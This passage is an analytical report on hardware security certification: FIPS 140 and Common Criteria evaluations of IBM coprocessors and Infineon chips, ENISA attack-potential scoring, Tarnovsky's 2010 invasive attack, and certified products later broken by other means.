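The Level 4 validation didn't catch the problem because its scope was narrower than the product that banks used. NIST's *Certificate #35* covers the 4758 with Miniboot layers 0 and 1, the software that starts the card and controls what it loads. IBM's documentation for this part came to almost 1,000 pages, and the formal verification of the software alone was longer and more complex than two PhD theses. But CCA ran above those layers, so the validation didn't cover it. A later validation, NIST's *Certificate #121*, added the operating system, and the card's overall rating fell to Level 3 even though its physical security stayed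 at Level 4.

Smith and colleagues had noticed part of this gap before the Cambridge team began work. FIPS 140-1 had rules for testing whether someone could break into the hardware, but no similar rules for software. Smith's group suggested that the highest level of the next standard might require some resistance to a free-form attack by a team of software specialists, as Level 4 already did for hardware.

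The attack is especially relevant to a device that must enforce rules on its owner. A bank can limit which of its programmers may send commands to the card, but an owner who attacks their own device already controls the server and can experiment with the interface for as long as they like without risking the hardware.

### Why the lack of a physical break is weak evidence

The Cambridge team's failure to break the hardware counts in IBM's favour, because the researchers were skilled and had several years, and IBM had published a lot about the card's design. But they were one university group, and the record is weak evidence of what a better-funded attacker could do.

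Attackers usually take the easiest route. Someone who can get the keys through CCA has no reason to spend months on the mesh, and the attacks Anderson had seen on high-end modules exploited logical flaws rather than physical ones. Physical research is also expensive when a failed attempt can destroy the sample. The organisations best able to pay for it include national laboratories, and a government that could open a 4758 would have good reason to keep it secret.

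A period with few attacks can make a device look more secure than it is, as happened with smartcards. Early cards survived partly because few capable people wanted to break them. Until about 1995, smartcard makers relied mainly on the chips' small size and obscure design, and on the difficulty of getting test equipment. This seemed adequate while the cards were used mainly in mobile phones, where hacking your own card only let you charge calls to your own account. Then satellite television companies began using smartcards to control who could watch, which gave students and pirates a reason to attack them.

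Designs can also fail long after their introduction. In the mid-1980s, IBM protected an earlier system by winding fine wire around it and embedding the wire in resin. In 2018, Sergei Skorobogatov showed on a different product, the Vasco Digipass 270, that a well-equipped attacker could reach a live chip behind this kind of protection. His result shows that decades without a published break don't prove that a design is strong, though the 4758's mesh is a better design and wouldn't necessarily fail too.

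The 4758's record also doesn't automatically apply to its successors. Anderson warns that a product may pass a test for leftover data with one make of memory chip, then fail with the same make bought a year later. The chip's manufacturer may have changed something that didn't matter to its other customers. A successor therefore needs its own tests, even if its mesh and sensors look much the same.

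### The current card and its certificate

NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) gives the 4770 an overall rating of Level 4. atsec tested the card, and NIST issued the certificate in August 2023 and updated it in March 2025. The certificate covers more than the first 4758 certificate did because it includes an application, IBM's Enterprise PKCS#11 firmware, as well as the hardware and operating system. It does not cover the card with CCA, which has a separate payment-industry certification according to Kisley's *PCI-HSM v4.0 certification for CEX8S/4770 on IBM Z16* (2023).

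The FIPS certificate had a sunset date of 21 September 2026, as did the one for the previous model, according to sec-certs' *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module* (2021). A FIPS 140-3 replacement may not come soon. No IBM coprocessor is named among the modules under CMVP review in sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), taken in September, or on the list of modules in laboratory testing that NIST published on 28 November. Both lists leave some entries unnamed, so IBM could still have a card under review or in testing.

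Federal buyers may have to settle for Level 3 in the meantime. One option is a general-purpose security module from Utimaco, validated at FIPS 140-3 Level 3. Existing customers can move to the validated version with a firmware upgrade and no new hardware, according to Utimaco's *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification*.

Level 4 hardware is rare, at least among atsec's customers. Entries in atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* dated January 2023 to August 2026 include nearly 30 hardware modules at Level 2, two at Level 3 and two at Level 4, both IBM coprocessors. Several of the Level 2 modules are Apple products with Level 3 physical security, so the overall level can understate a module's physical protection. If Level 4 work is as scarce at other laboratories, few testers get regular practice at attacking a mesh.

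## A smartcard chip in a Common Criteria laboratory

In February 2026 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certified a new security chip from Infineon at AVA_VAN.5. The chip, IFX_CCI_00007Ah, is a small 32-bit computer for smartcards, with its own encryption hardware. Unlike the IBM coprocessors, it has no mesh or aluminium shield. Infineon can deliver it as a bare piece of silicon, so the chip has to protect its keys from someone who can put it under a microscope.

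TÜV Informationstechnik, a laboratory in Essen, finished testing the chip on 18 December 2025. The public certification report from BSI (2026) outlines Infineon's security target, which follows a 2014 protection profile for security chips. The chip must guard against leakage of keys, physical probing, physical manipulation, malfunctions and abuse of its functions. A FIPS laboratory could complete a Level 3 test without trying most of these attacks. The certificate is for EAL6 with two additions, and EAL6 already includes AVA_VAN.5.

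### Design documents and special samples

A smartcard laboratory starts with the developer's own documents, whereas an outside attacker has to work out what is inside a finished chip. Lecture slides from TU Graz (2024) explain that the developer must supply design documentation, its own tests and source code, in amounts that depend on the assurance level. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement's *Requirements to perform Integrated Circuit Evaluations* (2006) calls for evaluators to follow circuit diagrams down to individual transistors, read the chip's source code and write their own attack software.

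This access can save months of reverse engineering, but it gives the laboratory an advantage that a real attacker would lack. The scoring rules in ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (second version, 2025) therefore add points for any secret information an attack needs. Design data still counts as secret if the developer has shared it only with authorised laboratories and certification bodies.

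The laboratory can also ask for open samples. In a chip evaluation, these are chips with unchanged silicon on which the evaluator can run any test software, and some of their firmware defences may be turned off. Samples with known secrets are a separate category, in which the evaluator has the keys in advance.

Laser attacks show why open samples help. The evaluator has to find the right spot on the chip, the right moment and the right amount of energy. A finished product may disable itself when it detects an attempt, so the search could use up a lot of chips. On an open sample, the evaluator can look for weak spots without this risk and then return to the real product with far fewer combinations to try.

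ENISA does not let laboratories routinely request open samples. The laboratory must describe the attack it has in mind, and the developer and certification body must agree. To test the Infineon chip, the laboratory used several copies loaded with different patches for different tests. BSI does not say whether any of them counted as open samples. The versions of the chip that Infineon sells differ only in which modules are blocked, so the laboratory tested a version with nothing blocked.

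### The search for an attack

Once the evaluators have the documents and samples, they look for attack paths. An attack path is the route from an untouched chip to a stolen secret, and it may take several steps, such as disabling a sensor before injecting a fault. ENISA lists the classes of attack that evaluators must at least consider.

In the list, "physical attacks" means invasive attacks, which read internal signals, change connections or access the memory. Attacks on sensors and filters disable the circuits that detect abnormal voltage, clock frequency, temperature or light, or find conditions that those circuits don't detect. Perturbation attacks inject faults, which can make the chip skip an instruction or misread a value. In fault analysis, the attacker compares correct and faulty encryption results to work out the key.

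Side-channel attacks form another class. In attacks on test features, the attacker tries to return the chip to the mode the factory used to check it. Attacks on the random number generator make its output predictable, which can also weaken defences that depend on random numbers. Software attacks exploit bugs, undocumented commands or weaknesses in the communication protocol. Attacks on application isolation use one program on a card to reach another program's data.

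In a side-channel attack, an attacker can train a machine learning model on a copy of the chip whose key is known, then use the model against the target. ENISA warns that this can defeat encryption that withstands attacks without such training. A Common Criteria evaluator who suspects this weakness can build the model and try it, rather than being limited to a fixed leakage test.

The evaluators choose the relevant attacks from the list in agreement with the certification body, and don't have to carry out every one. ENISA also encourages them to look for new attacks. They can change the test plan as they learn more about the chip. TU Graz describes evaluators starting with version 1.0 of the plan and updating it during the penetration tests.

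ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip, on top of the vulnerability analysis that comes first. A laboratory can depart from this figure if it explains its reasons to the certification body. Three person-months is enough for a serious attempt, but much less than a determined attacker could spend on a valuable target. BSI's public report does not give the time spent on the Infineon chip.

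### How an attack earns its points

If an attack works, the evaluators score it in two phases: identification, which is finding the attack and showing that it succeeds, and exploitation, which is repeating it on another chip of the same type. Under the rules, they assume that a different person repeats the attack with full instructions from the first attacker. ENISA calls this a worst case because rival criminals might not share what they know.

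The evaluators give each phase points for six factors and add the two phases together. The last column of the table shows the sum when both phases fall in the same category:

| Factor | Category | Identification | Exploitation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under one hour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Under one day | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| | Under one week | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| | Under one month | 3 | 6 | 9 |
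| | Over one month | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| | Over four months (only with measurements to support it) | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| | Not practical | * | * | * |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| | Multiple expert | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| | Sensitive | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| | Critical | 6 | 5 | 11 |
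| | Critical+ | 9 | * | * |
| | Not practical | * | * | * |
| Access to the product | Under 10 samples | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Under 30 samples | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| | Under 100 samples | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| | Over 100 samples | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| | Not practical | * | * | * |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 | 15 |
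| Open samples or known secrets | Public or not required | 0 | – | 0 |
| | Restricted | 2 | – | 2 |
| | Sensitive | 5 | – | 5 |
| | Critical | 9 | – | 9 |
| | Not practical (known secrets only) | * | – | * |

An asterisk means the attack would be of no practical use to an attacker, and a single asterisk is enough for a "high" rating. If the developer claims the chip's package as part of its protection, a package that is difficult to remove adds up to two points for identification and four for exploitation. Needing several similar specialised test benches for an attack adds one point.

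A "proficient" attacker can follow existing instructions and use off-the-shelf tools, while an "expert" can also devise or adapt attacks. Restricted information is available outside the company under a non-disclosure agreement, and only a few people have access to Critical+ information. Equipment is classed mainly by purchase price. Tools up to €10,000 are standard, those between €10,000 and €200,000 are specialised, and anything above that is bespoke.

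The total determines how strong an attacker the chip can claim to resist:

| Total points | Resists attackers with this attack potential | AVA_VAN grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | None |
| 16–20 | Basic | 1 and 2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic | 3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | 4 |
| 31 and above | High | 5 |

A draft European standard for smartcard platforms, iTeh Standards' *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), also pairs moderate attack potential with AVA_VAN.4 and high with AVA_VAN.5. A chip therefore passes at AVA_VAN.5 only if every successful attack on it scores at least 31. The lowest score decides the result because an attacker can choose the easiest route.

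### A worked example

ENISA works through an attack on an imaginary chip. An attacker can use a laser to make the chip malfunction, for instance to get past an authentication check, and the chip's package offers no real protection.

| Factor | Assumption | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a month to find, under a week to repeat | 3 | 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
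| Knowledge | Public | 0 | 0 |
| Access | Under 10 samples, simple package | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised laser set-up | 3 | 4 |
| Subtotal | | 8 | 10 |

The total is 18, so the chip resists only basic attackers. In another version of the example, the developer glues the same chip to a second chip that it needs in order to work. Separating them without damage is very difficult, which adds two points for identification and four for exploitation. The total rises to 24, or enhanced-basic, so the product could now meet AVA_VAN.3, although the silicon is as vulnerable to the laser as before. The product is still seven points short of AVA_VAN.5.

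The price of the equipment an attack needs can also decide whether a chip passes at the top grade, AVA_VAN.5. Suppose an expert takes just under a month to find an attack and just under a week to repeat it, needs sensitive design information to find it, and needs a focused ion beam machine for both phases. If a low-end machine costing less than €200,000 is enough, the equipment counts as specialised, the attack scores 15 + 12 = 27, and the chip fails. If the attack needs a high-end machine costing more than that, the equipment counts as bespoke, the score is 17 + 14 = 31, and the chip passes.

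This hypothetical chip could carry an AVA_VAN.5 certificate even though one expert could break it in a month. A large company or a government could easily pay for that. "High attack potential" is a demanding threshold for bank cards, but meeting it does not put a chip beyond every attacker's reach.

The scale also distinguishes poorly between attacks that take a lot of time or money. An attack that takes five months gets the same points for time as one that takes two years, and a €250,000 machine gets the same points as one that costs several million. An attack can take too long to be practical, but ENISA says the cut-off depends on how the card is used. A week is too long if the bank cancels a stolen card's keys within days, but even a year-long attack may be worthwhile if the card holds a key for the entire system.

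If an attacker extracts a master key shared by every chip, evaluators generally give no points for exploitation, because anyone with the instructions already has the key. In the ion beam example, the total would fall from 31 to 17. Giving each chip its own key therefore raises the score, as well as limiting the damage from a successful attack.

A real attacker might not be able to get open samples, so the evaluators score the attack twice, once with the samples, including points for how difficult they are to obtain, and once without them. The lower score normally counts. If the attack is impractical without the samples, the chip can still get a high rating, but only if such samples are not publicly available and the developer formally states that users of the finished product cannot access the function in question. The evaluators must also consider whether the attacker could use a less protected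 product from the same family instead of the open samples.

### Skills and machines

Smartcard laboratories need very different equipment from the knives and dental picks that the CMVP suggests. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement requires them to have unrestricted access to the tools for the relevant attacks. Its examples include microscopes, probe stations that touch wires inside a chip, laser cutters, chemical etching tools, electron microscopes and focused ion beam machines. These examples date from 2006, and BSI's report cites a more recent EUCC document on minimum requirements for these laboratories.

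Many of an evaluator's skills come from failure analysis, the work chipmakers do to find out why a chip has stopped working. Both jobs involve opening the package, removing layers and probing or rewiring circuits, but the evaluator is looking for a secret rather than a fault. The evaluator must also know the physics of semiconductors, digital and analogue circuit design, cryptography and the mathematics of side-channel analysis. The Recognition Arrangement says this expertise takes years of relevant experience and short courses are no substitute.

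A laboratory can hire an ion beam machine and an operator instead of owning a machine, as long as the evaluator is present and directs the work. Hiring makes sense because the machines are expensive and difficult to run, and the evaluator should direct the work because the operator may be used to repairing chips rather than attacking them. The laboratory must also protect the vendor's samples and information while they are at another site.

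ENISA says that evaluators may have to reconsider a "bespoke" rating if an attacker could rent the equipment. Prices also fall over time. In 2006 the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement classed all ion beam machines and electron microscopes as bespoke, but ENISA now counts low-end versions of both as specialised. An attack that works with one of these cheaper machines can score four points lower across the two phases, even though the chip has not changed.

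### A shared list of attacks

ENISA's public document only outlines each class of attack. The details are in a confidential document, *Attack Methods for Smartcards and Similar Devices*, which BSI lists among the guidance for the Infineon evaluation. Certification bodies can also give laboratories past examples of how to score an attack. Without this shared information, a chip might pass because its laboratory did not know about an attack that another laboratory routinely used.

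Chipmakers, card makers, laboratories and certification bodies contribute to the shared material through expert groups, the best known of which is the JIL Hardware Attacks Subgroup (JHAS). JHAS also helps decide when an attack is no longer new. A new attack earns points for the time and expertise it took to develop. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), on which ENISA's document is based, explains that a certification body sets the date when these points end and JHAS harmonises it. An attack that was original research a few years ago can therefore become routine and receive a lower score.

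The method has spread beyond the official schemes. GlobalPlatform, an industry body that writes standards for secure chips, has a group of attack experts that uses the same JHAS ratings (GlobalPlatform, 2026).

The version of the confidential list that BSI cites dates from May 2022, more than three years before TÜV Informationstechnik finished its work. The evaluators could use newer attacks, and their own research should have covered some of them. But the shared list keeps laboratories up to date only if members revise it, and outsiders cannot see what it leaves out.

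### The verdict and what stays confidential

The Infineon chip passed. BSI describes the penetration tests in just four sentences. The evaluators considered all the security functions, tried attacks that altered the chip and attacks that did not, and concluded that the chip resists attackers with high attack potential in its intended environment.

The rest of the public report is more detailed. It identifies the exact hardware and software versions, the laboratory, the factory and the distribution centres in Germany, Singapore and Shanghai. It also lists every cryptographic function and marks those that fall short of a 120-bit security level. BSI did not rate the strength of the algorithms as part of the certification, and the chip still supports older options such as 1,024-bit RSA, so AVA_VAN.5 does not mean that every function on the chip is a good choice.

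The security target also has a public version, with sensitive material removed. The full version and the laboratory's technical reports are confidential. Infineon sends its security guidelines to customers as personalised files, which should make a leak easier to trace.

No attack scores are public, and a chip would get the same certificate whether every attack failed or one succeeded with exactly 31 points. A buyer cannot tell which happened, how many chips the laboratory destroyed, which machines it used or which attacks it decided not to try.

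Under the international Common Criteria arrangement, other countries recognise this certificate only up to EAL2, along with the components for fixing flaws. This excludes the difficult part of the evaluation, the AVA_VAN.5 vulnerability analysis. A US agency can take that result into account, but the arrangement doesn't oblige it to.

### Software on top of the chip

To make a bank card or passport, another company adds an operating system and applications to a certified chip, and the finished product needs its own certificate. In this composite evaluation, a second laboratory relies on the results for the chip and concentrates on the new software and how it uses the hardware. ENISA estimates that this testing takes one to three person-months at AVA_VAN.5.

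The second laboratory needs more than the chip's certificate, so TÜV Informationstechnik wrote a separate confidential report on the Infineon chip for later evaluators. Some of the chip's defences work properly only if the software configures them or adds its own measures, and Infineon's security guidelines explain how. The later evaluators must check that the software developer followed the guidelines, because a card can be weak even if its chip passed every test.

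*EUCC Certificates* (2025), from the certification body TrustCB, lists a layered product, NXP's JCOP operating system running on an NXP secure chip. It received a certificate with AVA_VAN.5 in August 2025 after the laboratory SGS Brightsight evaluated it. Its overall level is EAL4+, lower than the Infineon chip's EAL6, but both products had to meet the same grade of resistance to attack.

Composite evaluation saves a lot of repeated work, since one chip may be used in many different cards. But if the first laboratory misses a flaw in the chip, later laboratories may rely on its results instead of checking the same part of the chip again, and so miss the flaw too.

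### Five years, with regular checks

The Infineon certificate is valid until 16 February 2031, five years after BSI issued it. But BSI says the certificate confirms the chip's resistance only on the day of issue, because attacks improve. BSI recommends regular reassessment, for example every year, if other evaluations or a user's risk management depend on the result. Until the chip is reassessed, users are supposed to respond to new attacks through their own risk management.

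Some Infineon chips go through certification often. BSI certified the same family of chips in successive years, under the seventh and eighth versions of the family's certificate (BSI, 2024; BSI, 2025). This is a better record than a single certificate that runs for five years without another evaluation.

Recertification can reuse earlier results. In July 2026, BSI recertified an older Infineon chip until July 2031, and the process reused specific results from the previous evaluation (BSI, 2026). The chip's hardware manual dates from December 2020, but its security guidelines are from February 2026. Infineon can respond to better attacks by issuing new guidelines instead of changing the silicon, but the guidelines only help if software developers follow them, and cards already in use may be impossible to update.

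### Objections to the system

The vendor pays for the test, provides the samples, has to agree before the laboratory gets open samples, and can challenge a score before certification. If the parties disagree, the certification body makes the final decision. In this case that was BSI, a government agency that monitors each evaluation to keep ratings consistent. This is a good safeguard when the dispute is over whether an attack deserves 29 points or 31. It is less convincing when a laboratory never tried a promising attack, because there is no score to dispute and BSI would have to notice the gap itself.

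The secrecy is easier to justify for attack methods than for results. Detailed instructions would help criminals, and ENISA's scoring assumes that repeating an attack is much easier once someone has written it down. But a certification body could publish the number of person-months spent on testing, or the lowest score, without describing any attack. Vendors might worry that a score of exactly 31 would attract attackers or put off customers, but buyers could compare chips more easily. At present, buyers have to trust the people who have read the confidential reports.

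Scores also depend on judgement. Two evaluators could disagree about whether an attack needs an expert or only a proficient technician, which can change the score by up to five points across the two phases. ENISA leaves ambiguous cases to the laboratory and admits that countries have not yet agreed on standard methods for removing packages. Written definitions, price bands and shared examples narrow the room for disagreement, and the laboratory must justify each choice in its technical report. The scores are still imprecise, so a chip just above the threshold may be no better than one just below it.

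Evaluators often estimate the exploitation phase of an attack instead of carrying it out, and they may stop after recovering part of a key if they can show how an attacker would get the rest. This often makes the test stricter, because the laboratory can count an attack against the chip without spending months on the last steps. If the developer challenges a well-founded estimate, the laboratory must do extra tests, and it cannot drop other planned attacks to make time for them.

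Estimates are riskier when they favour the vendor. To claim that an attack would take more than four months, the laboratory needs measurements that show how the time grows. Intuition or a lucky success is not enough. This standard is reasonable when the remaining work is repetitive, such as collecting more power measurements. It protects less against an attacker who finds a shortcut, because the measurements only show how long the known method would take.

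## The 2010 invasive attack on a certified Infineon chip

On 2 February 2010, at the Black Hat security conference near Washington, Christopher Tarnovsky explained how he had opened an Infineon security chip and read its secrets while it was running. Tarnovsky, a former US Army computer security specialist, ran a small chip-analysis company called Flylogic. Less than three months earlier, BSI had certified chips from the same family as resistant to physical attack.

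### Which chip he broke

Tarnovsky's slides, *Deconstructing a 'Secure' Processor* (2010), don't name the chip. Wilson's *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* (2010) called it the SLE 66 CL PE, and *Hacker extracts crypto key from TPM* (2010) placed it in the SLE 66CLX360PE family.

BSI certified the SLE66CLX360PE smartcard chip and ten closely related chips on 19 November 2009 at EAL5+ with AVA_VLA.4 (BSI, 2009). AVA_VLA.4 was the top grade for resistance to attack in an older version of Common Criteria and the forerunner of AVA_VAN.5. TÜV Informationstechnik, which also tested the 2026 Infineon chip, was the laboratory. Its evaluators reused and reassessed penetration tests from a 2008 certification, including physical tampering with "highly sophisticated equipment", and added some new attacks.

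Infineon also made trusted platform modules (TPMs), and a day later BSI certified one of them, the SLB 9635, at EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.4, after testing by the same laboratory. The BSI (2009) report lists an oscilloscope and laser equipment for the physical part of the penetration tests, but no focused ion beam machine. In December, Infineon (2009) announced that the SLB 9635 was the first TPM to pass the "most stringent security tests currently defined for PC security". The British government's information security authority had also approved it for data classified as RESTRICTED.

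Tarnovsky said he had read almost all the code from a TPM, as well as data from the licensing chips in Microsoft's Xbox 360, according to GCN's *Engineer shows how to crack a 'secure' TPM chip* (2010). But Peter Laackmann, a senior product security manager at Infineon, said the processor Tarnovsky had cracked was intended only for smartcards. Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* explains that a TPM is basically a smartcard chip with an extra port. The disagreement still matters because the smartcard chip had to withstand a stronger attacker than the TPM did. Certificates apply to exact versions, and the published accounts don't give the version Tarnovsky attacked, so although the chip he broke certainly belonged to a certified family, it may not have been a version that BSI had certified.

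### Time, equipment and result

A fine wire mesh covered the chip and was meant to disable it if someone cut through. The chip also had light sensors, encrypted memory and software traps. Tarnovsky got past the mesh with a focused ion beam and tapped the wires that carried instructions to the processor core, where the chip had to handle them unencrypted. He told GCN that he could get "any piece of information stored on the chip", including keys, although he still had questions about how parts of it worked.

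Most accounts say the project took six months, while Wilson reported about nine. In IOActive's *Blackhat TPM Talk Follow-up* (2011), Tarnovsky said he spent four of the six months on problems he would have faced with any chip of that generation, such as keeping a chip running inside the ion beam machine, and only about two analysing this one.

Reports disagree about what the $200,000 cost figure covered. GCN gave it as the commercial price of the reverse engineering, but *Hacker extracts crypto key from TPM* and IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Security Codes* gave it for laboratory equipment alone. Wilson reported that microscope time cost $350 an hour, and LinuxSecurity's *"Unhackable" Infineon chip physically cracked* put the microscope's retail price at around $70,000. On either account of the $200,000, a small company could have afforded the project.

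There is no published count of the chips Tarnovsky used up. He told Wilson that he went through many, and he could afford to because he bought them in bulk for pennies each.

### Infineon's reply

Tarnovsky said that Infineon first told him the attack was impossible, then went quiet when he sent a video and some of the code he had extracted. Infineon said publicly that it had known about this type of attack when it tested its chips. Joerg Borchert, a vice president in its chip card division, called the risk manageable because "you are just attacking one computer", according to CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked*. Laackmann said that TPMs could be cracked and that Infineon did not advertise them as uncrackable. He also said that the potential for the attack had been evident in an earlier evaluation and that the company's own researchers had apparently carried it out.

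The Trusted Computing Group, which writes the TPM standard, replied that it had never claimed a physical attack was impossible for someone with enough time, equipment, knowledge and money.

BSI does not appear to have responded publicly. It had certified an earlier version of the SLE66CLX360PE in 2007, and sec-certs lists that certificate as valid until September 2019, so the attack probably did not lead BSI to withdraw it. BSI (2010) certified another twelve chips from the SLE66 PE series in the year of the talk, possibly before it.

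Infineon and the Trusted Computing Group were right that a certificate does not rule out successful attacks above its threshold. In its report on the TPM, BSI concluded only that no attack scenario with "moderate" attack potential had succeeded.

But neither reply showed that the attack's difficulty exceeded the threshold. If evaluators already knew about the attack, they should have scored it, and Infineon could have settled the matter by publishing the score. Infineon argued instead that few people could repeat the attack and that each attack would expose only one machine's secrets. Those arguments would reassure an ordinary PC owner, but not a government with classified data on a stolen laptop.

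In his follow-up, Tarnovsky wrote that a Common Criteria certificate "does not mean much to an attacker armed with current tools", and mentioned a rival chip certified at EAL6+ whose protective mesh he considered surprisingly coarse. He analysed chips for a living, so he had a commercial interest in doubting certificates. But his advice to find out which laboratory evaluated a chip, and what that laboratory could do, was sensible.

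### A rough attack score

The published facts are enough for a rough score under ENISA's current scoring rules. The estimate below is unofficial, and the ranges reflect gaps in the public accounts:

| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 5–6 | 3–4 | About six months, then six or seven hours for Tarnovsky and perhaps longer for someone else |
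| Expertise | 5 | 2–4 | An expert found it, but a proficient technician with full instructions might be able to repeat it |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | No sign that he needed confidential design data |
| Access | 0–3 | 0 | Many cheap chips at first, then probably fewer than ten |
| Equipment | 3–5 | 4–6 | An ion beam machine, specialised or bespoke depending on its price |
| Open samples | 0 | – | No sign that he used any |
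| Total | 13–19 | 9–14 | |

The attack scores highest on equipment, and on the time and expertise it took to find. Its total is between 22 and 33. The pass marks are 25 for AVA_VAN.4 and 31 for AVA_VAN.5, so we can't tell from the public facts whether the attack fell below either.

Whether the chip passes AVA_VAN.5 depends largely on how the ion beam machine is classified. If it counts as specialised, the total is at most 29, even with the highest estimates for everything else, and a chip with this weakness would fail. If it counts as bespoke, the total could reach 33. The Common Criteria rules classed all ion beam machines as bespoke in 2006, so evaluators in 2009 may reasonably have rated the same attack high enough for the chip to pass.

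The four months Tarnovsky spent on general problems make almost no difference to the score. Without them, he would still have needed about two months, which earns five points for time, at most one point fewer than six months would. The score is therefore a poor guide to how much sooner an experienced laboratory might succeed.

### The cost of the second chip

Tarnovsky told GCN that once he had worked out the technique, he could get into another chip and read its data in six or seven hours. This changes the economics for anyone with more than one target. If the first success costs F and each attack costs r to carry out, the average cost of breaking n chips is

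average cost = F / n + r

Suppose F is $200,000 and each attack takes seven hours of microscope time at $350 an hour, so r is $2,450. The averages are then:

| Chips broken | Average cost per chip |
|---|---|
| 1 | $202,450 |
| 10 | $22,450 |
| 100 | $4,450 |
| 1,000 | $2,650 |

These figures leave out wages and chips ruined by mistakes, but they also assume that the attacker pays for the microscope for all seven hours. Anderson gives a lower rental price for ion beam machines, about $100 an hour, which would reduce r to $700.

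Time becomes a bigger obstacle than money when there are many targets. One person would need about 7,000 hours, or three and a half years of full-time work, to attack a thousand chips, though an organisation could use more people and machines. The owner of a data centre full of governed AI chips would have many targets, and would care far more about the time and money needed to repeat an attack than about what it took to discover it. But spoiling a chip would also be a much bigger loss for the owner than it was for Tarnovsky, who did not publish a success rate.

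Borchert's point about attacking a single computer holds only when each chip has its own secrets. Tarnovsky said his technique could be used to pirate satellite television or to make Xbox accessories without paying Microsoft's licence fee. If one extracted secret works in every counterfeit, the attacker needs to break only one chip. The attack would then receive no exploitation points, and the estimated total above would fall to between 13 and 19, far below the threshold for either certificate.

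### The same chip in a Level 3 coating test

The chip would probably pass today's Level 3 coating test because its hard package would survive. A chip in the same package with no mesh, light sensors or encrypted memory would also pass, because the tester would never get far enough inside to notice they were missing.

Tarnovsky removed the package with off-the-shelf chemicals, according to CBS News. This was an early and fairly easy step, but a FIPS laboratory doesn't need coating solvents for Level 3 work. Anderson writes that Level 3 devices were often easy for experts to attack.

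The smartcard chip's Common Criteria certificate gave more assurance than a FIPS 140 Level 3 pass would have, because a laboratory had tried to tamper with the silicon. But the public report contained no warning to buyers that a full break was possible, although Laackmann said Infineon had known about the attack for some time.

### Larger laboratories and newer chips

When IBM launched an earlier security module in 1991, it sorted attackers into three classes: clever outsiders with moderately sophisticated equipment, knowledgeable insiders, and funded organisations with teams of specialists and the most advanced tools. Anderson considers this scheme dated because outsiders can now rent the equipment once associated with funded organisations. Tarnovsky, for example, used the tools of the third class without having a team of specialists.

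His success puts an upper limit on the resources the attack required in 2010, and a larger laboratory could probably have done it faster. A team that already worked on chips of that generation would have known how to solve the problems that took him four months, and could have divided up the rest of the work. In *Cracking Security Codes*, Robert Charette guessed that government agencies had already done the same or soon would. He offered no evidence, but the guess was reasonable given that one person had managed it. Extra money would have sped up the work only to a point, though. Anderson says that skilled reverse engineers are scarcer than the equipment, which can be rented.

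The attack is much weaker evidence about current chips. According to Tarnovsky, the SLE66 design was based on one from around 1998, and opening its mesh carried no penalty. Laackmann called the family obsolete and pointed to its successor, the SLE 78, which keeps data encrypted even inside the processor, so an attacker who tapped the same wires should see only encrypted data. Infineon (2010) announced in June that BSI had certified the SLE 78 at EAL5+. An attacker would need a different method against such a chip, and Tarnovsky's six months are a poor guide to how long finding one would take.

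Smaller circuits alone are not enough protection. In a later talk, *25 Jahre Chipkartenangriffe* ("25 years of smartcard attacks"), Janke and Laackmann said that ion beam machines could get around conventional meshes and modify chips with 22-nanometre features and ten layers of metal. The SLE66 had features roughly ten times larger and only four layers. The SLE 78's internal encryption therefore mattered more than smaller circuits would have, although it could not protect against flaws in the cryptography itself. Researchers later found such flaws in other Infineon products.

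## Certified products broken without cutting into the chip

Tarnovsky needed an ion beam machine to read the Infineon chip. Other researchers have broken certified products without touching the silicon, and some did not need to handle the device.

When a certified product fails, it matters where the flaw was. If it lay outside what the laboratory tested, the buyer relied on the certificate for something it never covered, and the remedy is a wider test. If it lay inside, the laboratory missed it, and a wider test would not have helped. Four well-documented cases divide like this:

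| Product and year | Certificates | Was the flaw inside the tested scope? | What the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted USB drives, 2010 | FIPS 140-2 Level 2 | No, according to NIST | The drive and a PC |
| SafeNet ProtectServer security module, 2019 | FIPS 140-2 Level 3 | Apparently yes | Access to the server that sends it commands |
| RSA key generation in Infineon chips (ROCA), 2017 | FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria | The function was, but probably not its mathematics | A public key and computing time |
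| Digital signatures in Infineon chips (EUCLEAK), 2024 | FIPS 140 and Common Criteria | Yes under Common Criteria, probably not under FIPS | The device and equipment to measure it |

### USB drives that opened without the password

In December 2009 the German security firm SySS published a way to read encrypted USB drives from SanDisk, Verbatim and Kingston without the password. The method took seconds, according to IEEE Spectrum's *FIPS 140-2 Certified Flash Drives Have Security Flaw*, and the three vendors confirmed the problem in January 2010.

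The drives encrypted their contents with 256-bit AES, which SySS did not break. The weakness was in the program on the user's PC that checked the password. After a correct password, the program sent the drive an unlock message that was the same whatever password the owner had chosen. SySS wrote a tool to exploit this.

The affected USB drives had FIPS 140-2 Level 2 certificates, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure*. But Nextgov's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010) lists only the SanDisk and Verbatim models as certified, not Kingston's. Kingston recalled three ranges of drives. Verbatim and SanDisk issued software updates, and both said the fault was in the program on the PC, not in the drive.

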